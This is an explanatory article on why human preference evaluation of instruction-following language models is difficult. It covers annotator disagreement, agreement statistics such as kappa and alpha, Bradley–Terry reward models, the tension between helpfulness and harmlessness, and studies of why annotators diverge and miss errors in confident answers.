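# Why human preference evaluation of instruction-following models is difficult: annotator disagreement and the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness

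## How people are asked to compare model answers

Human preference evaluation measures language models by asking people to read two or more answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Developers use it mostly for instruction-following models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are trained to carry out requests written in ordinary language. The method remains difficult because people who read the same answers often choose differently, and because the preferred answer can change depending on whether the evaluator tells them to reward usefulness, safety or some mixture of the two.

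A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text on pages from the internet, which does not by itself make it do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used human judgements to turn GPT-3, a plain text predictor, into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Annotators also sorted customers' requests, and found that about 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming and only about 18% were for classification and question answering. Sample prompts include requests for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career and for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and befriends a seal. A program cannot check the bear story against an answer key, as it could a sum, because many different stories would do.

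OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on professional tasks from 44 occupations. Its main measure is comparison by human experts, because these tasks are hard to grade automatically. The experts weighed structure, style, format and relevance as well as correctness, and took over an hour on average for each comparison.

Human comparison is still widely used to evaluate the newest models. Arena (2026) is a public website where visitors vote between answers from unnamed models. On 22 November 2026, its text ranking had 427 models and 9,241,799 votes, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in first place. In June, the company claimed more than 82 million votes across all its rankings. A second public ranking, Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, had gathered roughly 7,000 to 24,000 votes for each of its leading models by March 2026.

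AI models now do part of the judging too, and in some evaluations people check their decisions. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese repeated roughly 100 of an AI judge's comparisons in each language, without seeing its decisions. Other evaluations use no human voters. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), two AI models judged 400 pairs of answers after being instructed to take the user's point of view.

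### The procedure

An evaluator first chooses the prompts, and this choice can favour one model. Ouyang and colleagues drew their test prompts from customers whose requests they had not used in training. They suspected that prompts written for InstructGPT would put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they ran a second test on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Arena visitors vote on answers to their own questions, so they know what they meant to ask, whereas the contractors who judged InstructGPT had to infer a stranger's intention from the text alone. Ouyang and colleagues concede that the contractors could misread what the user wanted.

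Each model then answers the same prompts. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single answer is a small sample. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues collected three answers from each model for every task and had three experts compare each answer with a human professional's work, for a total of nine comparisons per model on each task.

Evaluators hide the models' names from annotators so that reputation does not sway the vote, but hiding the models' identities completely is difficult. The GDPval team removed model names from the files but did not change the style, and the experts may have recognised some of the models because OpenAI's often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

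The order of the answers needs similar care, because some readers favour whichever they see first. Shuffling the positions, or balancing them exactly, spreads this bias evenly over both models. *Before Bringing It Up* put the baseline answer first in exactly 40 of every 80 pairs. Its judges were AI models, but the precaution works the same way for people.

The criterion, the question the annotator has to answer, can be narrow. In *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026), raters saw a reference layout and two attempts to reproduce it, and chose the closer one. Arena's voters instead pick the better response, and each voter decides what "better" means.

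Evaluators also try to make sure that people look at the outputs before voting. The layout study included pairs with one empty and broken candidate to catch raters who were choosing at random. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which released 6,858 Arena votes between AI-built websites, kept only votes from users who had spent between one and ten minutes with the sites. It also dropped ties and pairs with almost identical outputs. This cleaning suits a dataset meant for testing automatic judges, but it removes many of the cases in which people found it hard to choose, so readers can't tell from the cleaned data how common those cases were.

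The last step is to merge the votes and report a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins. For example, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes a small check in which three non-experts compared a model with a further-trained version of itself on 150 prompts. The paper gives each annotator's counts separately, and the percentages below are calculated from those counts.

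| Annotator | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate, ties left out | Wins and ties together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 77 | 58 | 15 | 57.0% | 61.3% |
| Second | 82 | 51 | 17 | 61.7% | 66.0% |
| Third | 68 | 70 | 12 | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| All three pooled | 227 | 179 | 44 | 55.9% | 60.2% |

On the same 150 pairs, the third annotator's preference went slightly the other way from the first two, a difference lost in the pooled 55.9%. The result also depends on how ties are counted. The third annotator's figure is below one half if ties are left out and above it if they are added to the wins. Both conventions are in use. GDPval's headline figure for Claude Opus 4.1, 47.6%, is the share of answers that experts judged as good as the professional's work or better. Scale's ranking of voice models, described in *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026), counts a tie as half a win. Voters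 can mark a tie as "both good" or "both bad", but the score treats them the same, so two excellent answers have the same effect on it as two useless ones.

### Comparisons, rankings and ratings

In the simplest format, pairwise comparison, the annotator chooses between two answers and is sometimes allowed to declare a tie. In a ranking, the annotator puts several answers in order. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues showed annotators between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four answers yield 6 and nine yield 36. Ranking requires much less reading than making each comparison separately, but the 36 comparisons all come from one person looking once at one prompt, so they are not 36 separate opinions. When the team shuffled the comparisons into the training data as if they were unrelated, the model they were training overfitted,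 meaning that it learned the particular examples too closely to do well on new ones.

An absolute rating scores one answer on its own. The same annotators rated the overall quality of each InstructGPT answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violent content or gave harmful advice. A model with poor answers can win every comparison if its opponent's answers are worse, and only ratings would show that its answers are poor. But annotators have to use the scale in the same way, and one person's 5 may be another's 6. Comparisons avoid this problem, which is one reason most public rankings use them.

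### From votes to scores

To rank many models, or to predict votes nobody has cast, evaluators need to turn choices into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer (or each model) a score s and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

If A has a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability that an annotator prefers A is 1/1.37, or about 73%. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same 73%, because the probability depends only on the difference. Equal scores give 50%. The formula can also be used to calculate the difference in scores from a preference rate. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of about 1.7.

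Small gaps between models' scores mean very little. On 22 November 2026, the first model on Arena's text ranking led the second by seven points. If those points follow the chess convention, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, the leader would win about 51 of every 100 comparisons in which voters picked a winner. Arena treats models within five points of each other as statistically indistinguishable.

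Because the formula uses one score per answer, it cannot distinguish indifference from disagreement. It returns 50% both when every annotator finds two answers equally good and when half of them strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B.

### The same votes train the model

Developers also use preference judgements to train the models they evaluate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Ouyang and colleagues carried it out, annotators first write examples of good answers, and the language model is trained to imitate them. Annotators then rank answers from the model, and developers use these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers annotators will prefer. Finally, developers train the language model on new prompts to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for departing too far from how it answered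 before this stage.

The reward model is trained with the Bradley–Terry formula. For each pair, the training penalty is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the answer the annotator chose. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scored that answer 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if it scored it 1 point below. If two annotators choose different answers from the same pair, their total penalty is smallest when the two scores are equal. The reward model therefore learns to rate the answers as equally good, even though each annotator preferred one of them.

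A flaw in the judgements therefore affects both training and evaluation. If annotators are too easily impressed by confident wording, the reward model scores it highly, the language model becomes more confident, and the next group of annotators with the same weakness records an improvement. Ouyang and colleagues note that their method fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values.

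Since July 2026, Arena has used a reward model trained on millions of visitors' votes to cast automatic votes on new releases before enough people have voted. In the company's own test, the resulting ranking correlated with the later human ranking at above 0.98. That is a good result for a substitute, but it also means that the automatic votes reproduce any habit the voters share.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

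Helpfulness and harmlessness, the two criteria that cause most of the difficulty, got their standard names in December 2021. That month, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, proposed that an assistant should be "helpful, honest, and harmless". The paper describes a helpful assistant as one that makes a clear attempt to do the task or answer the question, as concisely and efficiently as it can. It asks for details it lacks and ideally steers the user away from an ill-informed request. A harmless assistant avoids offence and discrimination, politely refuses to aid a dangerous act such as building a bomb, and takes care with sensitive or consequential advice.

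An appendix gives broader versions, in which the helpful assistant always tries to do what is in people's best interests and the harmless one always tries to avoid doing anything that harms them. The two versions of helpfulness can lead an annotator to prefer different answers. If someone asks for praise of a weak business plan, praise completes the task, but criticism may serve the person better.

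Askell and colleagues knew that helpfulness and harmlessness overlap. If harm is never in a person's interest, and failing to serve that interest always counts as harm, one criterion would be enough. They kept two because it is easier in practice to distinguish active harm from a withheld benefit. They also expected conflicts, both within one person's interests (an honest answer can hurt) and between people (helping someone build a bomb can harm others). They noted that what counts as harmful varies with people, cultures and context. But the comparison screen in their study showed two responses and typically asked for the most helpful and honest one. The question did not mention harmlessness, although they could use a very similar screen for safety work.

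### Three assumptions

These comparisons rest on assumptions about what a vote means, which evaluators seldom state. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, identify three: each annotator has a preference about the answers, the task captures that preference, and combining the votes recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. They focus on RLHF but extend the argument to model evaluation.

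Each assumption can fail separately. A person may have no preference between two bland greetings and pick one only because the interface requires a choice. A person with a firm view may take "helpful" to mean informative when the evaluator meant practical. Two people who both understand the question may want different things, so merging their responses cannot recover a common answer. Ghafouri and colleagues still expect the assumptions to hold reasonably well when annotators share an understanding of the criterion, have stable views and use an interface that does not distort those views. They think many comparisons with a clear difference in quality meet these conditions.

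How to interpret the 150-prompt check depends on the third assumption, and the counts alone can't show whether it holds. If it holds, the third annotator's 70 losses partly reflect error around a verdict that all three annotators share, and pooling their judgments is right. If it fails, that annotator was looking for something else in the answers, and the pooled 55.9% averages judgments on two different questions.

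## How often annotators agree

To measure how often annotators agree, an evaluator has to compare their votes on each prompt. The totals from the 150-prompt check aren't enough. The first two annotators had similar totals, but with those totals they could have given the same verdict on as few as 9 of the prompts or as many as 143.

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two annotators give the same judgement. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) defines it for chatbot comparisons as the probability that two randomly chosen judges agree on a randomly chosen question, and reports agreement between humans of over 80%. Whether that is high depends on how often the same people would have agreed by chance, without reading the answers.

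### Correcting for chance

Two people who flip coins to choose between two answers will agree half the time. If each picks the first answer at random 90% of the time, still without reading either answer, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

An extreme case appears in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), where three experts checked labels on 25 records of AI systems doing scientific work. The experts agreed 92.6% of the time, but almost everything they checked deserved the label "correct". Their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.067, which implies that they would have agreed about 92% of the time by chance. The low score doesn't mean that the experts were careless, because the sample had too few incorrect cases to test whether they could recognise one.

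The usual correction for two annotators is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate, and p_e is the rate expected if the annotators chose independently, each using every option as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance. In *DeepSurvey* (2026), experts compared automatically written literature surveys, and their kappa with each other averaged 0.70. As a check, the paper also included a voter that chose at random, whose kappa with the experts was −0.0016.

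Suppose two annotators each judge the same 100 pairs of answers, with no ties allowed:

| | Second chose A | Second chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chose A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| First chose B | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 75 of the 100 pairs (both choose A on 45 and B on 30), so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.75. One chooses A 60% of the time and the other 55%, so by chance both would choose A in 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 of cases and B in 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18, which makes the expected agreement, p_e, 0.51. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51), or 0.49. If they had instead both chosen A on 72 pairs and B on 3, and disagreed on the other 25 (13 one way and 12 the other), the agreement rate would still be 75%, but p_e would rise to 0.74 and kappa would fall to 0.05.

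Kappa also depends on how the evaluator records the votes. Annotators preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. If the evaluator shuffles the answers' positions and records each vote as "left" or "right", chance agreement is about 50%. If the evaluator records the same votes by model name, chance agreement is 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%. Two annotators who agreed on 80% of those pairs would have a kappa of 0.60 by the first method and 0.22 by the second. Both values are correct, but the first compares the annotators with people who choose at random, and the second compares them with people who choose InstructGPT 85% of the time without reading the answers.

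Cohen's kappa needs exactly two annotators who have judged the same items. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups, provided that every item has the same number of votes. When annotators have seen different subsets of the items, which is common in large projects, Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o/D_e

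D_o is the average disagreement between votes on the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between votes drawn at random from the whole dataset. Alpha can be computed even when some votes are missing. It can also treat options as ordered, so that a win vote and a loss vote count as a bigger disagreement than a win vote and a tie vote. If no votes are missing and the options are treated as unordered, alpha and Fleiss' kappa are almost identical.

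Evaluators often interpret these scores using fixed cut-offs. *SocialPersona* (2026) treats an alpha above 0.80 as strong, 0.67 to 0.80 as moderate and anything lower as tentative. Its three annotators reached 0.79 on the fluency of a chatbot's replies, 0.71 on their concreteness and 0.65 on their coverage. The paper describes all three scores as moderate to substantial, although 0.65 is below its cut-off for moderate.

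None of these measures can be calculated from Arena's public votes alone, because visitors judge answers to their own questions and each pair normally gets only one vote.

### Published rates

The InstructGPT team screened its contractors partly on how well their rankings matched the researchers' own. The contractors it chose agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

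Anthropic reported a lower figure the same year in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Its researchers judged about 320 comparisons that crowdworkers had also judged, and agreed with them about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Anthropic had let the crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and had chosen them for the quality of their writing rather than for their agreement with others. The dataset had already left out comparisons in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference, which should have made agreement easier. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was a poor one, because their preference model (another term for a reward model) was also several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

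*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou et al., 2024) compared highly trained in-house annotators at the Chinese company Baichuan with people hired from the general public. Both groups judged 209 items, each a prompt with two answers from the same model, and marked the first answer as better, the same or worse. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of items. In most disagreements (25.5% of items), one group preferred an answer and the other rated the two the same. The groups preferred opposite answers on the remaining 4.5%.

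Later studies asked experts to judge more demanding work. GDPval's experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) hired 46 contractors with degrees in the relevant subjects to grade documents found by search systems, then used the grades to infer which of two systems each contractor favoured. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's medical answer met a stated criterion. In *MKA* (2026), three experts gave pass or fail verdicts on explicit criteria for professional tasks.

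| Study | Who was compared with whom | Task | Ties | Agreement rate | Published kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Screened contractors with each other | Ranking answers to customers' prompts | Allowed in rankings | 72.6% | – |
| InstructGPT | Unscreened contractors with each other | Same | Allowed in rankings | 77.3% | – |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with crowdworkers | Choosing the more helpful or more harmful chat answer | None | About 63% | – |
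| Yan and colleagues | Trained annotators with public hires | Comparing two answers from one model | A separate verdict, which had to match | 70% | – |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Experts in the same occupation | Comparing a model's work with a professional's | A tie against a win or loss counts as half agreement | 70.8% | – |
| *DeepSurvey* | Pairs of experts | Comparing literature surveys | A separate verdict | – | 0.70 |
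| Schmidt and colleagues | Pairs of contractors | Favouring one of two search systems | Two-way picks, chance one half | 72.1% | 0.42 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Physicians | Deciding whether an answer met a criterion | None | 77.5% of cases unanimous | – |
| *MKA* | Three experts | Pass or fail on explicit criteria | None | 99.8% | 0.996 |

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The physicians were more likely than Anthropic's researchers to agree by chance, so the table doesn't show that they are more consistent. They passed 77% of answers, so they would have agreed about 65% of the time by chance, compared with about 50% in a balanced two-way choice like the one Bai and colleagues used. The physicians' kappa is a little under 0.4.

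How ties are counted can shift an agreement rate even further. The two Baichuan groups gave identical verdicts on 70% of items. GDPval's rule, which gives half credit when one side declares a tie and the other doesn't, would raise this to about 83%. A third method counts only items on which both groups picked a winner. Yan and colleagues report that, among samples with a "better" or "worse" verdict, 77% of verdicts were the same and 6.5% were opposite. The remaining 16.5% must be items on which only one group picked a winner. Excluding them leaves agreement on 77 of every 83.5 items, or 92%.

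GDPval's half credit also raises the chance level. Someone who always declares a tie would score at least 50% agreement with any other annotator, and two people voting at random, with wins, losses and ties equally likely, would average 56%. Patwardhan and colleagues did not report kappa or alpha because they considered these less suited to their ordered scores. The objection is fair for ordinary kappa, but the version of alpha used in *SocialPersona* is designed for ordered scores.

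Agreement also depends on how close the answers are. In GDPval it was highest for the weakest models, because experts could easily tell their work from a professional's. Agreement may therefore fall from one generation of models to the next because the models have improved, not because the experts are less careful. Similarly, physicians in HealthBench split on 38.5% of cases in which fewer than half of them passed the answer, but on only 1.9% of those in which almost all did. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since a case with a pass rate near one half has to be a split. When Borgohain and Mariathas left each physician's own grade out of the quality estimate, the relationship between quality and disagreement was weaker but still clear.

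How annotators are selected also affects agreement, though not always in the expected direction, as InstructGPT's unscreened contractors show. Agreement with a group's average is also different from agreement between individuals. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two clinical experts rated 60 emotional-support answers, with a kappa of 0.40 for one quality, called Endorse. Two AI judges scored 0.63 and 0.65 against the average of the two experts. The paper warns against concluding that the AI judges did better than the humans, because averaging removes some of each expert's variation. With only 60 answers, the experts' kappa was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

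Agreement was probably lower in GDPval (70.8%) than in *MKA* (99.8%) because the experts were asked different kinds of questions. Both papers calculated agreement with the same pairwise method and had experts judge professional tasks, but GDPval's experts had to weigh everything that makes one piece of work better than another, while *MKA*'s checked one stated requirement at a time. Evaluators can often raise agreement by narrowing the question like this, but they risk no longer measuring what they care about. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a university team that sought agreement by defining television violence so strictly that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

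### What disagreement does to a win rate

Imagine that model A gives the better answer on 60% of prompts, and that anyone who reads carefully can tell which answer is better. Now suppose that a share r of the votes is random, because some annotators are tired or click without reading. A's expected win rate is

w = (1 − r) × 0.60 + r × 0.50

Two annotators judging the same pair are both careful with probability (1 − r)² and otherwise agree half the time, so their agreement rate is 1/2 + (1 − r)²/2. The table also gives the approximate number of votes, one per prompt, needed for a 95% confidence interval around the expected win rate to exclude 50%.

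| Random share of votes | Expected win rate | Votes needed | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 92 | 100% |
| 20% | 58% | 146 | 82% |
| 40% | 56% | 263 | 68% |
| 60% | 54% | 596 | 58% |
| 80% | 52% | 2,397 | 52% |

Random votes pull the win rate towards 50% but never past it, so with enough votes the better model still has the higher win rate. Its measured lead will be too small, however, and adding prompts with one vote each does not fix this. If the true win rate is 60% and half the votes are random, the measured rate settles at 55% as prompts are added.

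Collecting several votes on each prompt brings A's measured win rate closer to the true 60%. When half the votes are random, a single vote is correct 75% of the time, the majority of three votes 84%, and the majority of nine 95%. Counting majorities instead of single votes raises A's measured win rate from 55% to 56.9% with three votes per prompt and to 59% with nine.

Schmidt and colleagues' document grades show the same benefit. The alpha for single grades was 0.571, but the reliability of a panel's average grade was 0.802. This is close to what the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in psychological testing, predicts for a panel of k people:

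reliability = kα/(1 + (k − 1)α)

For three annotators and an alpha of 0.571, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.80 for their average rating. This means that another panel drawn from the same pool would produce similar averages. It doesn't show that the ratings are right, because annotators who share a bias will reproduce it consistently.

Random error is only one possible explanation for a given agreement rate. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which is what we would expect if about a third of their votes were random and the rest were correct. The same rate would result if nobody made a mistake and each pair of responses divided people 84 to 16 because they wanted different things. In the second case, extra votes would only measure the split more precisely.

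Systematic differences between annotators and users are more harmful than random ones because they can change which model wins. Suppose that users prefer A to B by 60 to 40, but a share s of the hired annotators always choose B because its answers are longer. If the other annotators vote as users would, A's expected win rate is (1 − s) × 0.60, so A loses once s exceeds one sixth. At s = 20%, A's expected win rate is 48%, and 10,000 votes would give a 95% confidence interval of about one percentage point either side of that misleading figure.

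An evaluator who finds disagreement therefore needs to know how much of it is systematic. Borgohain and Mariathas tested whether physicians disagreed because some are stricter than others. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Differences between the criteria explained another 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. It includes both physicians' stable but differing opinions about particular answers and variation that would appear even if the same physician graded the same answer again, and the data can't separate the two.

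Asking the same person twice can help separate random error from consistent disagreement. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) included five repeated questions and measured each annotator's self-consistency separately from agreement between annotators. Annotators who contradict their own earlier answers are adding random error, which more votes can reduce. If they repeat their answers exactly and still disagree with their colleagues, more votes from the same people will not resolve the disagreement. Five questions are too few for a precise estimate, and annotators who remember their first answer may repeat it out of habit, which can make them look more consistent than they are.

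## How prompts, answers and question formats cause disagreement

Two careful annotators can prefer different answers to the same prompt, and the likely reason is often visible in the prompt or the answers. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for such reasons in two large collections of human judgements, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Both datasets had included only one merged label per pair of answers, so Zhang and colleagues worked with the datasets' creators to release the individual votes.

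### Pairs that divide annotators

MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four annotators who chose the better answer or declared a tie, and marked any preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five annotators who scored each answer's overall helpfulness from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between the two directly. Zhang and colleagues treated the difference between the two scores as the preference, counting a difference of 1 as slight and 2 or more as significant.

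A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this rule, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators had significant preferences in both directions.

HelpSteer2 had fewer diverging pairs but more direct conflicts. The scoring method may explain part of this, since two five-point scores can easily differ by 2. The prompts and annotators also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the scoring method.

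The public release of HelpSteer2 had only about 10,000 pairs because its creators dropped those with high annotator disagreement. A reward model trained on that release therefore learns from few contentious examples.

### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement in four classes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to test whether they could apply the list consistently. A pair could be assigned several causes.

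| Class | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": a self-description or a command line | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | Whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift: 356 words or 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | Two regional styles of hot pot: a list by feature or headings by city | 20% | 32% |
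| Style | Taste | A bean recipe in the manner of the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky": two different poems | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | Schrödinger's cat: a more technical or a plainer explanation | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet: none, or a list | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capability | A sum in garbled spelling: "not possible", or an attempt to interpret it | 4% | 4% |
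| Refusals | Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | A question that assumes Latinos are privileged: a softer or a firmer correction | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes and invented facts | A question in number theory: one answer proposed an unsuitable method | 14% | 24% |

PostgreSQL, in the first example, is a database program. One answer described it in the first person as a robust server that performs well, which suits someone who wants a character to talk to. The other showed only the line where a user types commands, which suits someone who wants to practise database commands.

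Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Earlier research had found that annotators favour long answers on average, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often differ in how much detail they want. Many people may therefore prefer the short answer even when the average preference is for the long one.

The paper concludes that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes, and that style or an underspecified prompt plays a part in over 75% of cases. This is plausible, but the researchers inferred the causes from the text of each pair, so they could see a difference in length, for example, but not whether it influenced anyone's vote. They also agreed only moderately with each other about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. The percentages for the different causes add up to more than 160% in each dataset, so a typical pair had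 more than one possible explanation.

The mix of causes of disagreement also depends on the prompts. Disagreements over which of two refusals was better made up 20% of the MultiPref cases and none of the HelpSteer2 cases, probably because MultiPref includes prompts that Anthropic collected to test harmlessness.

### How reward models and AI judges treat divided pairs

Training pushes a Bradley–Terry reward model towards equal scores on evenly split pairs. If this carried over to new pairs, small differences in score would identify the ones that divide people. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 500 new examples from each dataset. They calculated how often a pair that divided annotators had a smaller score difference than a pair on which they agreed. Guessing would give 0.5. A Bradley–Terry model trained on every individual vote had learned something about which answers win, but it scored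 0.438 on MultiPref and 0.489 on HelpSteer2 in this test, slightly worse than guessing.

Their alternative predicts a range of scores for each answer, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The difference between two answers then follows a normal distribution:

r_A − r_B ~ N(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

ρ measures how closely people's scores for the two answers move together. A score difference of up to 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a significant preference.

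If the mean difference is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.3, the model predicts that about 90% of annotators will declare a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will declare a tie, while 23% will significantly prefer one answer and another 23% the other. The formula therefore distinguishes indifference from disagreement, which a single score per answer cannot do.

This model scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. A related model that predicted the full distribution of five-point ratings scored 0.648 on HelpSteer2. The first model predicted the preferred answer about as accurately as ordinary models did, but it was still only modestly good at identifying divisive pairs.

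AI judges showed a similar weakness. On MultiPref, a judge using a standard comparison prompt named a winner about as often when people's preferences diverged (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). In a separate test on underspecified prompts, a judge scored answers that covered several interpretations 8.48 out of 10 on average, but answers that asked for clarification only 6.94. Judges also tended to favour answers that complied over answers that refused.

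The researchers then used one of their models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a set of real user requests with responses judged by an AI. In six cases, the request was unclear and one model asked for clarification. That model lost five times. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general tests of ability. This would stop the judge from penalising a reasonable policy, but it would also remove many of the requests where a developer has to choose which users to satisfy.

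### The same items in two formats

If the prompt and answers determine disagreement, the same items should divide people however the evaluator asks the question. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this on 720 pairs from the data Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. They recruited 33 students from a graduate computer science course. Each student rated individual answers from 1 to 5 and, at another time, for the same prompts, chose between the two answers or declared no preference. Two students judged each item for "quality", which the instructions deliberately left undefined.

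The two formats produced similar levels of agreement. Students gave the same verdict 59% of the time when they chose directly (kappa 0.40) and 54% of the time when the researchers derived the choice from their ratings (kappa 0.38). These results give little support to the common belief that comparisons are more reliable than ratings.

But students mostly disagreed on different items in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students' scores were at least three points apart. The two formats' lists of ambiguous items had an overlap of 0.25, where 1 means identical lists and chance would give a little over 0.1. Even the same student's verdicts in the two formats matched only 60% of the time, hardly more often than the verdicts of two different students who chose directly. The difference is clearer in kappa, which was 0.50 for the same student and 0.40 for two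 students.

To vary the annotators, the researchers replaced the students with small language models. In the main version of this test, they treated the answer whose wording was more predictable to a model as that model's preference. The overlap between the models' ambiguous items and the students' was below 0.07. Replacing people with models therefore changed the pattern of disagreement more than changing the format did. The study did not compare different groups of people. Its largest model had only 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the result may not apply to the much larger models now used as judges.

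Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous under all conditions, and that disagreement depends more on the design of the task and the choice of annotators. Their evidence for the first conclusion is weaker than it looks, because only two students rated each item and one careless rating could make a clear item seem ambiguous. If many items were listed as ambiguous by accident, the lists from different conditions would overlap little even if some items were always ambiguous. The students also did not repeat the task in the same format, so the study can't separate the effect of the format from ordinary inconsistency. Still, it gives a reason for caution about the causes Zhang and colleagues identify. Those causes can explain why a particular pair divided its annotators, but they don't show that the pair would divide another group.

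### Confident wording and missed errors

Some features of an answer influence most readers in the same direction, so they can distort a result without lowering agreement.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether confident wording has this effect. They asked five models for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to respond authoritatively and persuasively, or cautiously and uncertainly. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of the answers, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The researchers also checked 300 of the answers themselves.

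| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% of answers | 20.3% of answers |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

These figures exclude refusals, which the cautious instruction increased from 3.5% to 24% of answers. Compared with the researchers, crowdworkers marked errors about a fifth as often in ordinary answers, more than half as often in cautious answers and less than a tenth as often in assertive answers. The researchers found the most factual errors in assertive answers, where crowdworkers found the fewest.

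The researchers' own rates come from small samples, about 60 answers or fewer for each instruction, and they concede that their checks were not strictly unbiased. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be due to chance. The gap between their count and the crowdworkers' is much harder to explain by chance, especially for assertive answers.

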